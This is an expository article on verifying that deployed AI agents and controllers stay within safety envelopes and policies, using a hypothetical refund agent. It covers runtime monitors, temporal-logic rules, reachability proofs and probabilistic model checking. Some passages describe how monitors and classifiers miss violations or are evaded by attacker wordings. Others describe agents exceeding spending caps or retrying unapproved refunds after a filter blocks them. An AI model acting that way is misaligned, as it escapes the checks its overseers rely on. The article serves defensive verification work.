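# Verifying that deployed AI systems stay within safety envelopes and policies over time

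## What it means to verify behaviour over many executions

Verifying the behaviour of a deployed AI system means establishing that it stays within stated limits in everything it does while people use it. Some limits are physical, such as the distance a driverless car must keep from pedestrians. Others are policies, such as a bank's rules on who may approve a payment. A claim about behaviour covers thousands or millions of episodes, most of which have not happened yet, and the people who start them can do things the designers never thought of. Verification therefore differs from scoring a model's answers, where an evaluator marks each output and reports an average.

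Most of the vocabulary predates AI agents. Computer scientists developed it from the 1970s on for operating systems and other programs that run indefinitely and so have no final output to check. Agents built on language models (the technology behind chatbots, connected to software it can operate) add a difficulty. The designers of an automated trading system can inspect its strategy because they write it beforehand, but a language-model agent works out what to do after a request arrives, using whatever tools it has, so there is no finished plan to inspect before deployment. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes this as a shift from executing a course of action to generating one.

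### Systems, executions and traces

An imaginary online shop lets an AI agent talk to customers and pay refunds, in about a million conversations a month. The *system* here includes the language model, the payment tool it can call, the filter that checks each payment, the permissions on the shop's accounts, the monitoring software and the staff who approve large refunds, all as the shop actually runs them. The definition is this broad because, as Gopinath (2026) explains in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, the same model has different consequences when its permissions, memory, tools or users change, and a reply that is harmless as advice may matter a good deal once it triggers a payment.

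An *execution*, or run, is one bounded episode of the system's operation, such as a conversation for the refund agent or a trip for a taxi. Its *trace* is the recorded sequence of states, actions and events, where a state is whatever matters at one moment (the order, the sum paid so far, the approvals on file). The *environment* is everything outside the system that it reacts to, including customers, courier data and fraudsters. The *operating distribution* is the mix of users, inputs and circumstances that the system meets in use, with the frequency of each. It is the hardest of these to specify because it changes over time. For example, the mix of refund claims is different in the weeks after Christmas than in the weeks before.

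The same request can lead to different traces. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports paths that range from a handful of steps to thousands, and concludes that an agent has no single behaviour to verify in advance. The usual approach is to treat the system as the set T of all traces it could produce, and a rule as the set P of traces it allows. The system satisfies the rule when T ⊆ P. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses this formulation, and treats an execution that ends as though its last state repeated for ever, so that every trace is infinite and the same definitions apply to all of them.

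### Envelopes, policies and the shop's three rules

A *safety envelope* is a set of states that the system must never leave. In Foster's version, the envelope is S_safe, the acceptable part of the set S of all possible states. An agent satisfies it if every state the agent can reach, under any course of action it might generate, is in S_safe. This condition is demanding because it covers plans that nobody has yet seen the agent make.

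Checking whether a system is within its envelope requires only its present state. Checking whether it follows a *policy*, a set of rules on what it may, must or must not do, often requires knowing what happened earlier. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Either step alone is harmless, but taking them in that order may leak data. They therefore define a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, its path so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation around it, and returns a probability that the action would break the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the path.

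*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) uses "behavioral envelope" for a whole sequence of actions, while other work uses "envelope" for a set of states. The two uses are closer than they seem, because a designer can put memory into the state. For example, if the state includes a list of approved orders, a rule that an order must already have been approved can be checked against the current state alone.

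The shop has three rules:

- **R1.** The agent pays no refund above $100 without earlier approval for the same order.
- **R2.** Refunds across the whole service total less than $10,000 a day.
- **R3.** The agent refuses at most 1% of valid claims.

R1 is a common type of rule. *Agents as Software* (2026), a research agenda on the reliability of agents, lists a similar one, which forbids deleting a resource without prior ownership of it in the session. R3 is on the list because an agent that never pays anybody satisfies R1 and R2. Gopinath makes the general point with two bounds, L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max, which mean that the system's possible behaviours must include everything in a required set and nothing outside a permitted one. The upper bound alone would allow a system that refuses every useful task. But the lower bound requires only that the required behaviour remain possible, so an agent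 that paid one valid claim in a thousand might meet it. R3 is stricter because it sets a frequency.

### Three kinds of claim

"The agent keeps R1" is ambiguous, and the readings call for different evidence.

On the universal reading, the claim is that no execution ever breaks the rule. Good traces can't establish this, however many there are, because a single bad one would refute it. The claim must hold for everything customers could do, however rarely they do it.

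The probabilistic reading is that the *violation rate*, the probability that an execution drawn from the operating distribution breaks the rule, is at most p. One bad trace does not refute this claim, but a change in the customers might make it false even if the software stays the same, because the violation rate depends on both the system and how it is used. Gopinath warns against treating one reading as the other, because a probabilistic guarantee requires a stated probability model and a threshold of acceptable risk.

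An aggregate claim is that a quantity computed over many executions, such as a total, an average or a share, stays within a limit. R2 and R3 are of this kind. So is the objective that Kaptein and colleagues set for a company running a fleet of agents, which is to keep the expected number of violations within an acceptable bound. A company can meet that objective while some of its agents misbehave, provided the rest behave well enough to make up for them.

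### Safety, liveness and rules about many traces at once

Computer scientists classify rules about single traces by how a violation would show up. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions still in use. A *safety property* forbids some bad thing, and a trace that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after which nothing can undo the violation. Formally, P is a safety property if every trace σ outside P has a finite beginning σᵢ such that σᵢβ is outside P for every continuation β. R1 is a safety property because once $150 has gone out without approval, a manager's approval the next morning does not undo the violation. Safety in this sense need not involve injury, so a rule about parcels can be a safety property.

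A *liveness property* requires some good thing to happen eventually. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has a continuation β such that αβ lies in P. An example is "Every customer with an approved refund eventually gets the money." Even a customer who has waited three years can't prove a breach, because the money could still arrive. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) applies both notions to groups of cooperating agents. It treats safety as never entering a globally invalid or harmful state, and liveness as eventual progress toward a goal.

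Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Any such rule therefore splits into a part whose breach shows up in a finite record and a part whose breach never does. The second part is of little use to someone inspecting a deployed system, and the practical remedy is to add a deadline. The promise of payment becomes a safety property if payment is due "within five working days", because the promise is then broken at a definite moment.

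Some rules cannot be checked one trace at a time. Clarkson and Schneider's standard example is average response time. Consider 100 conversations with equally many replies, where the replies take half a second on average in 99 of them and 20 seconds in the remaining one. A rule that the mean response time in each execution must be below one second fails because of that one conversation, but a rule that the mean over all executions must be below one second holds, at about 0.7 seconds. Under the second rule, whether the slow conversation is acceptable depends on all the others. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a *hyperproperty*. An ordinary property is a set of allowed traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of allowed sets of traces, so the system as a whole passes or fails. Many confidentiality rules are also hyperproperties, because checking that a secret doesn't influence what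 an outsider sees requires comparing executions with different secrets. A requirement that the refund agent treat two customers alike when only their names differ would have the same structure.

If a system satisfies an ordinary trace property, it still satisfies it after an engineer removes some of the system's possible behaviours. Clarkson and Schneider show that this is not always true of hyperproperties, and R3 is an example. Suppose the agent refuses 18 of 9,000 easy valid claims and 70 of 1,000 hard ones. Its refusal rate is 0.88%, which is within the limit. The shop then moves the easy claims to a simple web form. The agent handles the remaining claims exactly as before, but its refusal rate is now 7%, which is over the limit.

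Unlike rules of this sort, R2 is an ordinary safety property if the trace is the history of the whole service, with all conversations interleaved in order of time and the day's running total in the state. The payment that brings the total to $10,000 breaks the rule. If the average refund is $40, that is the 250th refund of the day. A single conversation is not enough to check R2, because an $80 refund is allowed when the shop has paid out $3,000 that day but breaks the rule when it has paid out $9,950, even if the two transcripts are identical.

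This redrawing leaves much less evidence for testing R2 than for testing R1. A month of business supplies a million traces for R1 but only one for R2, or thirty if we make the generous assumption that days resemble each other.

The same treatment works for R3 if the shop fixes a period. A limit of "at most 1% in each calendar month" is settled when the month ends. Without a period, R3 limits the long-run share and is a liveness property, because enough later acceptances could always make up for a bad stretch. Checking R3 also requires knowing whether each claim was valid. Transcripts don't contain that fact, so somebody has to find out, for example, whether the vase arrived broken.

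### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose each conversation breaks R1 with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n conversations all go well is (1−p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one violation is 1−(1−p)ⁿ, and the expected number of violations is np. With p at 1 in 100,000:

| Conversations | Expected violations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
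| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

An agent that keeps the rule in 99.999% of conversations will thus break it about ten times this month, on average, and its chance of not breaking it at all is roughly 1 in 22,000. To have a 95% chance of a month without violations, the shop would need a violation rate of about 1 in 20 million conversations. Yet a tester who tries 10,000 conversations with this agent before launch has about a 90% chance of seeing no violations.

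The expected number of violations is the same whether or not they are independent, but the chance of a clean month is not. Real failures often come in clusters, such as when a faulty update goes out or a customer posts a trick on a forum. If violations came only in bursts of 1,000, and a burst happened in one month out of 100, the average would still be ten a month, but 99 months out of 100 would have no violations. A good record over a year would then be weak evidence about the next bad month.

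### Why good scores for the parts do not settle the matter

A shop might get its figure of 1 in 100,000 by multiplying two rates. The model attempts an unapproved refund in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and the filter misses 1 of every 100 such attempts. The result is right only if the filter misses 1% of the attempts that this model makes in this shop. If the filter was tested on violations collected elsewhere, and the orders that confuse the model also confuse the filter, the real rate of unapproved refunds is higher than 1 in 100,000, and neither measurement shows this.

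Accurate scores for every step would not be enough either when a rule applies to the steps together. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each passes the check on single purchases, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit. In another of their cases, the check happens too early. An insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The agent checks the account when the file shows $210,000, a later document adds $75,000, and nobody checks again. They argue from logic, without measurements, that a test of one step, however accurate, cannot answer a question that depends on other steps. The check on each purchase should therefore carry the running total, which makes it a check on the trace.

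In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a customer-service department in which five agents with different roles dealt in turn with the same customer. Each agent could approve up to $20 of compensation alone, but a customer was to receive no more than $40 a quarter in total. Across ten language models, 48 of 60 runs broke the cap, 47 of them through several agents' payments that were individually permitted. In about two thirds of the 48 runs, the agent whose payment broke the cap could already see the earlier total, and in only one did it acknowledge the cap, so lack of information was not the main problem. The researchers designed the simulation to produce this failure, with incentives that favoured generous payments, so the 80% rate is not an estimate for real businesses. The results do show that the failure can happen without an attacker and without any step exceeding its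 own limit. When the researchers changed the workflow's controls but not the model, none of 20 new runs broke the cap, although that result is still compatible with a true failure rate above 10%.

Scoring individual steps can also make a system look worse than it is. In a different simulation by Ma and colleagues, agents passed along notes about an unapproved discount. Wrong information appeared at some step in 96 of 150 runs, but in 60 of those the workflow stopped it before it reached the customer. Counting faulty handoffs would therefore have considerably overstated the harm to customers.

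### What could count as evidence

Evidence for a claim about the whole system comes from proof, sampling or monitoring.

A proof begins with a mathematical model of the system and its environment and shows that no trace of the model breaks the rule. Proof naturally suits universal claims, but its conclusion applies to the real service only if the model matches that service closely enough. For an agent that chooses its own course of action, Foster thinks a direct proof may be intractable or possible only in a vacuous form. He prefers to prove properties of a small mechanism outside the agent. In the shop, that could be a payment gate that blocks any payment above $100 without an approval on file, whatever the agent requests.

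Sampling means running the system many times, counting violations, and estimating the violation rate with a confidence bound to account for chance. The runs must come from the operating distribution, or there must be a known way to correct for the difference. There must also be a reliable way to judge whether each run broke the rule. A program can do this for R1, but R3 requires someone who can establish which claims were valid.

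In monitoring, a program reads each trace as it unfolds. Because it checks events as they happen, it doesn't need a forecast of customer behaviour. It does need a complete record, and to prevent violations as well as report them, it must be able to hold a payment before the money leaves. Kurady and colleagues point out that if a step deletes evidence instead of marking it as superseded, no later check can recover the violation. For R2, the record has to include every payment from every channel, including refunds that clerks pay by hand.

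## Writing an envelope or policy as a rule that can be checked

Proof, sampling and monitoring all need a procedure that takes a trace and decides whether it breaks the rule. A sentence in a policy document is rarely precise enough for that. R1 forbids refunds above $100 without earlier approval for the same order, but two competent programmers could write checkers for it that disagree. If the agent refunds $60 twice on one order, one checker might count two refunds under the limit and the other a single refund of $120. A *specification* is the rule with such questions settled, written in a language with an exact meaning.

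### From a sentence to a formula

The first step is to choose the events the rule is about. R1 needs two events. The shop's order system logs `approve(o)` when a manager approves a refund for order `o`, and the payment tool logs `pay(o, a)` when it sends `a` dollars for order `o`.

Next, the shop has to define what counts as a refund and what counts as an approval. Suppose it decides that each payment is a separate refund, that an approval covers any later refund on the same order, and that only the order system can create an approval. Treating each payment separately leaves a loophole for split payments, which would need its own rule. Because only the order system can create an approval, a customer's message saying "your colleague already approved this" doesn't count as one. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) treats consent the same way in its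 study of agents under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Only the application's own consent mechanism can create a consent event, whatever the user claims.

The formula itself needs a logic. *Linear temporal logic* describes how facts may follow one another along a trace. It combines yes-or-no statements about single moments, using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), with operators that refer to other moments:

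| Operator | Meaning at a given moment |
|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ holds now and at every later moment |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later moment |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every moment before that |
| ONCE φ | φ holds now or held at some earlier moment |
| φ SINCE ψ | ψ holds now or held earlier, and φ has held at every moment after that |

ONCE and SINCE belong to the past-time form of the logic. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses the future-time form to require a policy check before any refund: (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund. This means that either no refund happens until a check does, or no refund ever happens. The second half is necessary because U requires a check to happen eventually. The past-time version, G (refund → ONCE check), is shorter and easier to monitor because the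 verdict on each refund depends only on events already in the log.

Neither version is enough for R1. Here "refund" and "check" are bare yes-or-no facts, so an approval for order 12 would license a payment on order 17. *Metric first-order temporal logic* adds variables for data, such as order numbers and amounts, and time limits on the operators. R1 becomes:

G ∀o ∀a ((pay(o, a) ∧ a > 100) → ONCE approve(o))

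At every moment, for every order o and amount a, if the agent pays a on o and a is above $100, then o already has an approval. If approvals expire after 30 days, ONCE becomes ONCE[0, 30 days]. Here are two short traces to try it on:

| Time | Good trace | Bad trace |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | pay(12, 40) | approve(12) |
| 10:05 | approve(17) | pay(12, 140) |
| 10:20 | pay(17, 150) | pay(17, 150) |

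In the good trace, the payment at 10:00 is too small to trigger the condition, and the one at 10:20 follows an approval for order 17. In the bad trace, the payment at 10:05 complies, but at 10:20 the log contains no approval for order 17. The trace violates the formula at that point, and no later event can change that. A formula without order numbers would have accepted the bad trace, because an approval for a different order came first.

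How events are logged can also change the verdict. ONCE includes the present moment, so an approval logged at the same instant as the payment would satisfy the formula, although R1 requires an earlier one. A stricter version would apply ONCE from the previous moment back. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. One tool call often makes several facts true at once. If the log spreads them over successive moments, every time window in the rules stretches by the number of facts, without any warning.

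### Measuring by how much

Physical envelopes concern continuous quantities, such as distance and speed, for which a yes-or-no verdict discards useful information. *Signal temporal logic* applies the same kind of operators to measured signals over intervals of time. It also assigns each trace a number, called the *robustness* of the rule on that trace, which is positive if the trace satisfies the rule and negative if it violates the rule.

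The calculation follows the structure of the formula. For a simple condition x ≥ c, the robustness at one moment is x − c. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the minimum over the period and "eventually" the maximum. Suppose a driverless taxi must always stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, and on one trip the nearest pedestrian is 6, 3.5, 2.4 and then 5 metres away. The margins are 4, 1.5, 0.4 and 3 metres, so the robustness is 0.4. If the third reading had been 1.7 metres, it would have been −0.3. For R2, the robustness of a day is $10,000 minus the final total. A day that ends at $9,940 passes by only $60, which a manager would probably want to know. (A value of exactly zero settles nothing. R2 requires less than $10,000, so a day that ends on that figure breaks it.)

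Robustness depends on how the designer writes the rule. For a requirement on both distance and speed, it is the smaller of a margin in metres and a margin in kilometres per hour, which means little until someone puts the two on a common scale. Because "always" counts only the worst moment, a taxi that came too close once scores the same as one that came equally close all day.

### Rules that need counting

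Boolean past-time logic cannot express R3, which allows the agent to refuse at most 1% of valid claims. A formula over a fixed list of yes-or-no facts is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine can detect a third refusal, or a thirtieth with a long enough formula, but to compare refusals with claims it would have to store a difference that can grow without limit. Adding order numbers does not help, because the logic still cannot compute a percentage.

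One solution is to count outside the logic. Xiao and colleagues' monitor keeps running totals, and the formula only compares them with a bound, as in G (transfers ≤ 2). Another is a language with arithmetic built in. An extension of metric first-order temporal logic has operators for counts, sums and averages over a time window, and stream languages such as TeSSLa compute running quantities from incoming events. With either approach, R3 for a calendar month becomes:

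G (month_end → 100 × refused_valid ≤ valid)

Without the condition "month_end", the agent would break the rule if it refused the first valid claim of the month, because its refusal rate at that moment would be 100%.

### Connecting the formula to the world

Each basic statement in a formula needs a procedure that decides whether it is true of a given event. Computer scientists call this *grounding*. For R1, grounding is easy because the payment tool logs the order and the amount as separate fields. It is harder for a rule against sending personal data to outsiders, because personal data has to be recognised in free text, usually by a classifier. When the classifier errs, the check returns the wrong verdict even if the formula is correct.

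Kahani and colleagues wrote four GDPR principles as rules and tested how labeling errors affect a monitor that enforces them. They ran it on customer-service, airline, medical and banking agents under attack. When the classifier that labels data categories worked perfectly, the monitor stopped every violation. When the researchers deleted 10% of the labels at random, up to 12% of violations got through, depending on the rule and the agent. With half the labels missing, up to 60% got through. Adding false labels at a 10% rate caused false alarms on up to 16% of harmless conversations. The rule on declared purposes was unaffected because it doesn't use those labels. More violations would probably get through in practice than with random deletion, because an attacker can look for wordings that the classifier always misses.

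Missed violations don't always come from grounding errors. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe traces from a benchmark of customer-service procedures, where most facts come straight from the log. Giving the monitor the correct value of the most influential fact, whether the agent's main action had succeeded, raised the share of violations caught from 75.1% to only 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to rules missing from their library.

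Free text can also contradict the structured fields. In a scenario by Kekatos and colleagues, a medical aircraft's manifest lists "cargo" in the structured field, and only the free-text description mentions ammunition. Their monitor can return "probably" as well as definite verdicts, so that a classifier's guess is not treated as an established fact.

### Letting a language model write the formula

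Writing temporal logic takes training that most policy authors lack, so researchers have turned to language models to translate policies into it. But a model's output can be valid and still have the wrong meaning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) highlights a test on Planetarium, a benchmark in which a model turns a description of a task into the input language of planning software. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote valid code 96.1% of the time, but the code had the intended meaning in only 24.8% of cases. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

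More recent models are much better at translating natural language into linear temporal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and graded the 450 formulas by hand. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) used software to test whether each formula was logically equivalent to a reference.

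| Material | Source | Share with the right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Planning problems | Dantas and colleagues | GPT-4o 24.8%, best fine-tuned model 34.2% |
| 15 software requirements, first attempt | Newcomb and Ochoa | GPT 5-mini 63%, GPT 5.2 83% |
| 678 robot instructions | Schön and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra 88.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 91.0% |
| 1,992 sentences, many with nested conditions | Schön and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra 73.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 74.0% |
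| 599 commands to a mine rover | Schön and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra 96.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 97.2% |

The rows differ in task, target language and model, so they don't measure progress over time. Schön and colleagues also gave the models a list of basic statements to choose from, while Newcomb and Ochoa's models had to write their own, and badly formed statements were among their most common errors. Even at the best rate in the table, 97.2% per rule, translations would need a lot of checking. Xiao and colleagues formalised 37 rules from one set of customer-service policies, and a translator with that rate and independent errors would get all 37 right about a third of the time.

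Some mistakes are hard to see. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements permits a manual override except under two named conditions. A typical wrong answer amounted to "if neither condition holds, the override is available", which doesn't restrict the override when one of them does hold, so a system that always allowed it would satisfy the formula. Only 17% of the six models' first attempts at this requirement were correct. The equivalent mistake with R1 would be to write "if a manager has approved, the agent may pay", which doesn't forbid anything.

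A compiler will not catch a rule that misstates the policy. *ActPlane* (2026) reports that a model turned 607 policies for agents into rules that compiled, all within two attempts. Compiling shows only that the grammar is right, so two other agents cross-checked the rules and people reviewed 100 of them. Xiao and colleagues translate each formula back into English for a person to read. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) limits the model to filling in a small template, from which a conventional program builds the policy. The easiest safeguard is to run each formula on a few traces whose correct verdict is already known. These must include bad traces, because a rule that forbids nothing will still give the correct verdict on every good one.

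### What agreement between versions shows

Writing the same rule in several languages is another way to find mistakes. Kahani and colleagues wrote their four GDPR rules as a Python program, which did the blocking, and again in Rego, a policy language that an outside auditor could run. The two versions gave identical verdicts on all 720 test traces. They also wrote the rules in metric first-order temporal logic and ran them with a tool called MonPoly, whose verdicts matched the Python program's on all 400 traces in that comparison.

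The agreement between versions is good evidence that they express the same rule, at least for situations like those in the tests. A slip in the Python code would probably have shown up as a disagreement. But the same team wrote all three versions from the same reading of the law, so any error in that reading would appear in all three. The versions also depend on the same labelling of events, so their agreement is not evidence that the labels match what happened.

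Kahani and colleagues call their rules "one reasonable reading" of the GDPR. To check them, they gave GPT-4o mini the text of the law, without their formulas, and asked it to judge 251 conversations that their own test had counted as violations. The model agreed on all the erasure cases and 99% of those about collecting too much data, but on only 71% of the consent cases. They attribute the gap to real doubt about when using a support channel for another purpose requires consent. GPT-4o mini is a small and by now old model, so its disagreement doesn't prove the consent rule wrong, but a lawyer reviewing the rules should start with that one.

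### Vague rules, conflicting rules and who decides

Some policy language is hard to formalise because its writers never settled what it meant. A "valid claim" in R3 could be one that meets the shop's published terms, or one that an experienced clerk would accept. Other rules are clear but depend on facts missing from the log. Xiao and colleagues' 37 rules exclude any that required looking something up in the company's database. Excluding such rules is sensible, but a report of no violations then covers only the rules in the library, so its readers need a list of the rules left out.

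Rules can also conflict. Xiao and colleagues search for sets of rules that no trace could satisfy together and report the smallest such sets. This search finds direct contradictions but misses a more common problem. Suppose the shop promises to pay every valid claim within five working days. A customer has a valid claim for $150, and the only manager is on holiday. The agent must now break either R1 or the promise. The search would miss this conflict because both rules hold whenever managers answer in time. To find it in advance, an engineer has to check whether the agent could keep every rule whatever the people around it do, a property called *realizability*. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a requirements tool, FRET, that supports this analysis.

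The shop could state an assumption, such as that managers answer within three days. Xiao and colleagues' rules have a separate place for assumptions, so a late manager would count as a failure of the agent's surroundings and not of the agent, though the customer would still be waiting for the money. The shop could also let R1 override the promise, or let the promise override R1 for amounts up to $200. Analyzing the formulas can't settle which option to choose, because that depends on whether the shop would rather risk a wrong payment or an angry customer. The choice belongs to whoever is responsible for the policy, which is management for the shop's policy and ultimately regulators and courts for the GDPR. If nobody asks them, the engineer who writes the formula decides by default.

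## Proving that a model of the system stays inside its envelope

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a model meets a specification. The model lists the states the system can start in and, for each state, every state that could come next. The verifier may prove that no trace of the model breaks the specification, find a counterexample (a trace that does), or run out of time or precision and leave the question open.

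For a machine steered by a neural network, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one time step as:

next(x) = { x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ : ε ∈ E }

Here x is the current state, F the physics, u(x) the action the network chooses, B the effect of that action on the state, and δ the length of the step. The disturbance ε, such as a gust of wind, can take any value in the set E, so the result is a set of possible next states.

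### Computing every state the system could reach

*Reachability analysis* applies this step repeatedly to the whole set of starting states and checks that the result never touches an unsafe state. Suppose a driverless taxi brakes for a pedestrian who is standing still. It starts 30 to 32 metres away at 9 to 10 metres per second, and its brakes take off 4 to 5 metres per second each second. A crude model that uses the speed at the start of each second gives these ranges:

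| Time | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 to 32 m | 9 to 10 m/s |
| 1 s | 20 to 23 m | 4 to 6 m/s |
| 2 s | 14 to 19 m | 0 to 2 m/s |
| 3 s | 12 to 19 m | 0 m/s |

The taxi stops at least 12 metres away, well outside its 2-metre limit. The proof takes four lines of arithmetic and covers infinitely many combinations of speed, distance and braking.

The ranges also include combinations that can't happen, such as a taxi that is 20 metres away and moving at 4 metres per second after one second. Only a taxi that started at 10 metres per second could be at that distance, and its brakes can't slow it by 6 metres per second in that time. The proof is still valid with these extra states, because if the larger set is safe, so is every state the system can actually reach. But they can make a safe system look unsafe, and the excess tends to grow with each step. Verifiers reduce it by dividing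 the starting states into smaller cells, tracking how the variables depend on each other, or working backwards from the unsafe states.

The result also depends on the pedestrian's movement. If the pedestrian may walk towards the taxi at up to 2 metres per second, the minimum distance after three seconds is 6 metres, which is still acceptable. After six seconds it is zero, which a proof covering only the first three seconds would not show.

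### Checking a collision-avoidance controller in full

ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Engineers compressed its table of rules by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. Researchers have proved many facts about single outputs of these networks, such as that they command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead. But avoiding a collision also depends on how the aircraft move after each command and what the networks command next. Bak and Tran (2022) checked the networks and the aircraft's motion together in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

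They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every command, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They also rounded each state to a grid before passing it to the networks. This left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the networks instead of analysing their internals. Working backwards, they divided all near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at the same height, into 1,267,200 cases. For each case they computed where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, and whether the networks would then have given the command that led there. If a chain of these steps reached back beyond the system's range of about 60,000 feet, the near-collision could happen.

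The search usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, failed in the same situations. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, a small part of the intended range of 100 to 1,200. That proof took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. It applies to the version with rounding, so the deployed software would have to keep the rounding step for the proof to apply.

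Simulation would have missed much of this. For aircraft at the same height, random batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 near-collisions on average. But in 150 million encounters, no near-collision involved an own aircraft faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

Controllers that use camera images are harder to verify because the model must also describe every image the camera might produce. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports some of the strongest recent results, on an emergency-braking benchmark. Earlier work replaced the camera with a network that generates greyscale images, and the best verifier left 38% of the starting states undecided, meaning neither proved safe nor marked unsafe. The new procedure decided all of them.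 For the colour version, which nobody had verified before, the team trained a small image model whose only source of variation is a few physical quantities, such as lighting, and the procedure decided more than 80% of the states. These figures are not safety rates, because the decided states include those marked unsafe. The guarantee applies to a real car only to the extent that the generated images match what its camera sees.

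### Guarantees without a time limit

Most proofs of this kind cover a few seconds. *Vancomycert*, a 2026 case study of automated drug delivery, attributes the limit to approximation errors that compound from step to step. A *barrier certificate* avoids this problem because it doesn't follow the system through time. It is a function B that gives each state a number, low for the starting states and high for the unsafe ones. If no step can increase B, the system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one, however long it runs.

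Random systems need a weaker condition, because an unlucky step may increase B. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use three requirements:

- B(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
- B(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its present value.

Mathematicians call a quantity with the third property a *supermartingale*. If all three properties hold, the probability of ever leaving the envelope from a starting state x₀ is at most B(x₀). This bound holds because, if we freeze each run at the moment it leaves, the average of B over all runs never rises above B(x₀). B is at least 1 for every run that has left and at least 0 for the others, so the share that has left can't exceed B(x₀).

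For example, suppose the shop's manager starts the day with three refunds waiting and goes home when none are left. The shop wants the number waiting never to reach ten. Each event is either a new arrival, with probability 1/3, or a refund cleared, with probability 2/3. For k waiting refunds, let B(k) = 2ᵏ/1,024. This is never negative and equals 1 when k is 10. Its expected next value is (1/3)·2ᵏ⁺¹/1,024 + (2/3)·2ᵏ⁻¹/1,024, which equals 2ᵏ/1,024, its current value. The chance of ever having ten waiting is therefore at most 8/1,024, or 0.8%, however long the day lasts. The exact chance is 0.7%. But if arrivals make up 40% of events, the last requirement fails, and the true chance is 4.2%, about five times the certified limit.

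It is hard to find a suitable B for a complicated system, so researchers often train a neural network to act as B and then verify that it meets the three requirements. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reports doing this for much larger networks than older solvers could handle. A learned certificate may still be wrong where training data were thin or conditions have changed, so Cao and colleagues keep testing theirs during operation.

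Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use another way to get guarantees with no time limit. They start from a rule about acceptable actions that has already been proved safe for all time. For a car following another, the rule might always allow full braking but allow acceleration only when the gap is large enough. They then only have to prove that the network's choices always obey the rule, which doesn't require tracking the car's motion over time. On a benchmark for vertical aircraft collision avoidance, they proved safety for all time in some scenarios and listed every unsafe region in others.

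### A refund agent with four states

Some systems break a rule occasionally whatever their designers do, and the useful question is how often. *Probabilistic model checking* answers it for a model that moves between states with known probabilities, called a *Markov chain*. The earlier estimate for R1, 1 in 100,000, allowed for only one unapproved request per conversation. Now suppose the agent often tries again after the filter blocks it:

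| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Unapproved request | 0.001 |
| Conversation | Closed | 0.999 |
| Unapproved request | Violation (the filter misses it) | 0.01 |
| Unapproved request | Unapproved request (blocked, tries again) | 0.79 |
| Unapproved request | Closed (blocked, gives up) | 0.20 |

Let q be the chance that an unapproved request eventually leads to a violation. The request may cause one immediately, with probability 0.01, or the agent may try again, with probability 0.79, and face the same chance q. So q = 0.01 + 0.79q, which gives q = 0.01/0.21, or about 0.048. The violation rate is 0.001 × 0.048, or about 48 per million conversations instead of 10.

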